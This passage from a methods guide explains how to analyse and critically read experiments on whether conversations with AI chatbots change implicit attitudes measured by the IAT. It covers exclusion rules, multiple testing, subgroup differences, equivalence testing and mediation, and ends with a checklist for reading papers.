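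The exclusion rules are a more serious problem. The researchers intend to exclude students who stray from the structured conversation or who don't feel they cooperated with the avatar as equals. A student who is uncomfortable with Black people may be less likely to feel they cooperated as equals with a Black avatar. Excluding such students would make the Black-avatar group look less prejudiced even if the conversations had no effect.

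Manfredi and colleagues published the plan on 12 June 2025. As of December 2026, no results appear to have been published.

### The main comparison and who belongs in it

In the chatbot experiment, the team should preregister one primary comparison: the main group's average D minus the baseline condition's, three days after the last conversation, adjusted for the pretest where there is one. The preregistration should include the analysis code, which the team can test on invented data. All other comparisons are secondary, whatever their results.

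The same document should state the exclusion rules. The standard rule about responses under 300 milliseconds is acceptable because it removes people who did not really take the test, but the team should report how many people the rule removes from each group. If it removes 8% of the main group but 2% of the baseline group, the two groups may no longer be comparable.

The team should analyse everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, including people who hardly used the assistant. Leaving those people out would bias the result in the same way as unequal dropout. For example, if many of them are busy parents who strongly associate women with family, the rest of the main group will score lower on average even if the conversations had no effect. Dropping people who skipped their conversations in the group assigned to talk about phones might not correct this, because different kinds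 of people may find those conversations tedious.

Analysis by assigned group estimates the effect of being offered the conversations. If the team wants the effect of actually having them, it can divide by the share who did. An effect of 0.15 with 75% taking part becomes

0.15 / 0.75 = 0.20

This assumes that the offer had no effect on people who ignored it, and that nobody in the baseline group had similar conversations elsewhere.

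### Several outcomes

The experiment has four main kinds of outcome: the IAT, the Affect Misattribution Procedure, the direct questions and the choices between grant applicants. If the chatbot affects none of them and the outcomes are unrelated, the chance of at least one significant result is

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05/4 = 0.0125. Holm's method is slightly less strict but protects equally well against false positives. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, and so on, and stops at the first failure. With p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.20, only 0.004 passes under Bonferroni, while 0.015 also passes under Holm because it is below 0.05/3, or about 0.0167.

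Correcting for multiple tests reduces power. At a threshold of 0.0125, detecting an effect of 0.20 takes about 558 people per group, compared with 392 at 0.05. This is a good reason to name a single primary outcome, which the team can test without correction.

The team may also decide to claim a change in implicit attitudes only if both indirect measures shift. This claim needs no correction for multiple testing, because a false alarm would have to occur on both measures. But requiring both makes a true effect easier to miss. If each test has 80% power and their errors are unrelated, both will detect it only 64% of the time.

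### Differences between subgroups

Suppose the effect is 0.25 among women (p = 0.01) and 0.15 among men (p = 0.13), each with a standard error of 0.10. It's tempting to conclude that the chatbot affects women but not men. The right test looks at the difference between the two effects:

(0.25 − 0.15) / √(0.10² + 0.10²) ≈ 0.7 standard errors

This gives a p-value of about 0.48, so the data provide almost no evidence that men and women differ. Kiritchenko and colleagues based their advice to tailor replies to age and gender on separate p-values of this kind.

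Testing whether an effect differs between groups takes many more people than testing a single effect. Detecting an effect of 0.30 that is the same for everyone takes 348 people in total. If the conversations instead have an effect of 0.30 on women and none on men, the team needs about 348 people in each combination of gender and condition, or almost 1,400 in total, to detect the difference. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, says that such a test generally needs at least twice as many people per cell, and so at least four times as many overall. If men show 30% of the women's effect instead of none, the number of people needed doubles again.

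*How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* explains that the number of people needed also depends on the pattern of the effects. If the chatbot raises scores by 0.30 in women and lowers them by 0.30 in men, 348 people in total are enough. But researchers rarely have good reason to expect a complete reversal. The team should name one or two subgroups beforehand and treat findings about any others as ideas for a new study.

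### Associations or response caution

If D differs between the groups, the team can then fit a racing diffusion model to find out which part of people's performance changed. They can calculate the gap between the two pairings in ease of decision and in response caution, then compare the main group's gaps with the baseline group's.

The subgroup mistake can also happen here. Suppose the effect on ease is 0.15, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.28, and the effect on caution is 0.10, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.23. Only the first is significant, but this does not show that the associations changed while caution stayed the same. The team has to test whether the effect on ease is larger than the effect on caution, and report both intervals.

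The researchers should also check the model before using it. They can simulate responses from groups that differ only in caution, fit the model to those responses and see whether the estimates show a difference in caution. If the estimates show a difference in ease instead, the model is unsuitable for this purpose with this amount of data.

Sometimes a few items produce most of an effect. Epifania, Anselmi and Robusto (2022), in *Filling the Gap Between Implicit Associations and Behavior*, analysed every response of 74 students on an IAT about dark and milk chocolate. People sorted "joy" much more accurately when milk chocolate shared a key with good words, but their accuracy on "agony" barely changed. A similar analysis of the chatbot experiment could show that people had only become quicker at sorting "salary" because the assistant used the word constantly. This kind of analysis estimates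 speed and accuracy separately, so it can't replace a diffusion model for distinguishing ease from caution.

### When a null result means something

A small study will usually produce a p-value above 0.05 even if the chatbot has a real effect, so such a result does not show that there was no effect. Researchers can use equivalence testing to check whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter.

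Suppose the team has set its smallest effect of interest at 0.20 in either direction. It tests 800 people per group and observes an effect of 0.05, with a standard error of √(2/800) = 0.05. It then runs two one-sided tests:

Is the effect above −0.20? (0.05 + 0.20) / 0.05 = 5 standard errors

Is the effect below 0.20? (0.20 − 0.05) / 0.05 = 3 standard errors

Both figures exceed 1.645, the threshold for a one-sided test at 5%, so the team can conclude that the effect lies between −0.20 and 0.20. An easier way to get the same answer is to calculate the 90% interval:

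0.05 ± 1.645 × 0.05, or about −0.03 to 0.13

and check that it falls entirely inside the limits.

With 100 people per group, the same observed effect would have a 90% interval from −0.18 to 0.28. The result would not be significant either, but the true effect could be larger than 0.20, so we could conclude only that the study was too small.

An effect can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. With 2,000 people per group and an observed effect of 0.10, the 90% interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.15. The chatbot has probably changed the scores, but by less than the team considers important.

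Brysbaert calculates that limits of ±0.20 require 430 people per group for 80% power, assuming the true effect is zero. Limits of ±0.10 would require about four times as many. Some researchers prefer a Bayes factor, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. They would need about 1,200 people per group to find strong evidence for no effect with common default settings.

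The team must set the equivalence limits in advance, since almost any study can demonstrate equivalence if the limits are wide enough. A finding of equivalence applies only to the observed score. If that score has a reliability of .50, the limit for the underlying association would be 0.28.

### Why mediation analysis cannot show that the score changed behaviour

If the conversations change both IAT scores and the choices between grant applicants, researchers will want to know whether the change in scores caused the change in choices. They usually test this with a mediation analysis, as Forscher and colleagues did. But the experiment randomizes only who has the conversations, not their IAT scores, so this analysis alone can't show that the scores caused the change in choices.

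Imagine that a traditional upbringing gives people higher scores and also makes them favour male applicants, while the scores themselves have no influence on anyone's choices. Within each group, scores and choices then correlate at, say, .20. If the conversations raise scores by 0.30 standard deviations and leave the choices as they were, the analysis multiplies these two figures and gives a mediated effect of

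0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06

With enough people, this indirect effect is statistically significant, even though the choices did not change at all. The analysis also reports a direct effect of −0.06, because the two effects must add up to the total of zero. A researcher could explain that negative effect after the fact as resistance to the chatbot.

Accounting for upbringing would help, but the researchers can't measure everything that affects both scores and choices. The order of the tasks is also a problem. In the chatbot experiment, participants choose between applicants before they take the IAT, so their choices could influence their scores. Reversing the order would let the IAT influence their choices instead.

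To test the link properly, researchers have to randomise changes to the score itself. After the conversations, they could give a random half of each group an exercise that returns scores to their earlier level. If the conversations change choices only among people who weren't given the exercise, the score, or something that changes with it, probably affects choices. The exercise might affect choices in other ways, though, so the researchers should repeat the experiment with a different exercise. Alternatively, they could randomly assign people to several procedures that move the score by different amounts and see whether choices change in proportion.

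Either design would need thousands of people. By the earlier estimate, a large shift of 0.50 in the score would change behaviour by about 0.08. Detecting an effect of 0.08 takes 2,450 people per group, and showing that the exercise removes it takes about 4,900 in each of four groups. For most practical purposes, it is enough to compare the choices of the randomly assigned groups directly, which shows whether the chatbot changed behaviour, regardless of how it did so.

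### A checklist for reading a paper

| What you can spot in the paper | What may be wrong |
|---|---|
| The researchers call a change "unconscious" but did not ask participants what they noticed | An IAT score can't show whether people were aware of an attitude or an influence |
| The comparison group did nothing, or used no AI | The novelty of the system or the time at a screen could explain the difference |
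| Everyone took the IAT before and after, with no comparison group | Practice alone usually moves scores towards zero |
| The order of the two pairings differs between the groups, or the researchers don't report it | An order effect could look like an effect of the AI |
| The paper contains D scores but no speeds or error rates for each pairing | Participants may have become more careful in one pairing |
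| Each group has 50 people, and the effect is just large enough to be significant | The study could detect only an overestimate |
| The researchers chose the sample size from a published average or a small pilot | The study may be too small for the true effect |
| The main comparison in the abstract differs from the one in the preregistration | The researchers may have picked it after seeing the results |
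| Several outcomes or subgroups have p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, with no correction | Some of these results are probably due to chance |
| The effect is "significant in women but not in men", with no test of the difference | Men and women may have responded in the same way |
| The groups were equal in size at the start but not at the end | Different kinds of people may have dropped out |
| The researchers excluded people for what they did or felt during the AI session | The groups may no longer be comparable |
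| "No effect" rests on a p-value above 0.05, with no interval or equivalence test | The study may have been too small to find an effect that matters |
| The only test came minutes after the AI session | The change may have disappeared within a day |
| A claim about behaviour rests on a mediation analysis or on correlations from other studies | Nobody has shown that changing the score changes what people do |
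| The researchers give the name of a chatbot but no version, instructions or transcripts | Nobody can check what participants saw or repeat the experiment |
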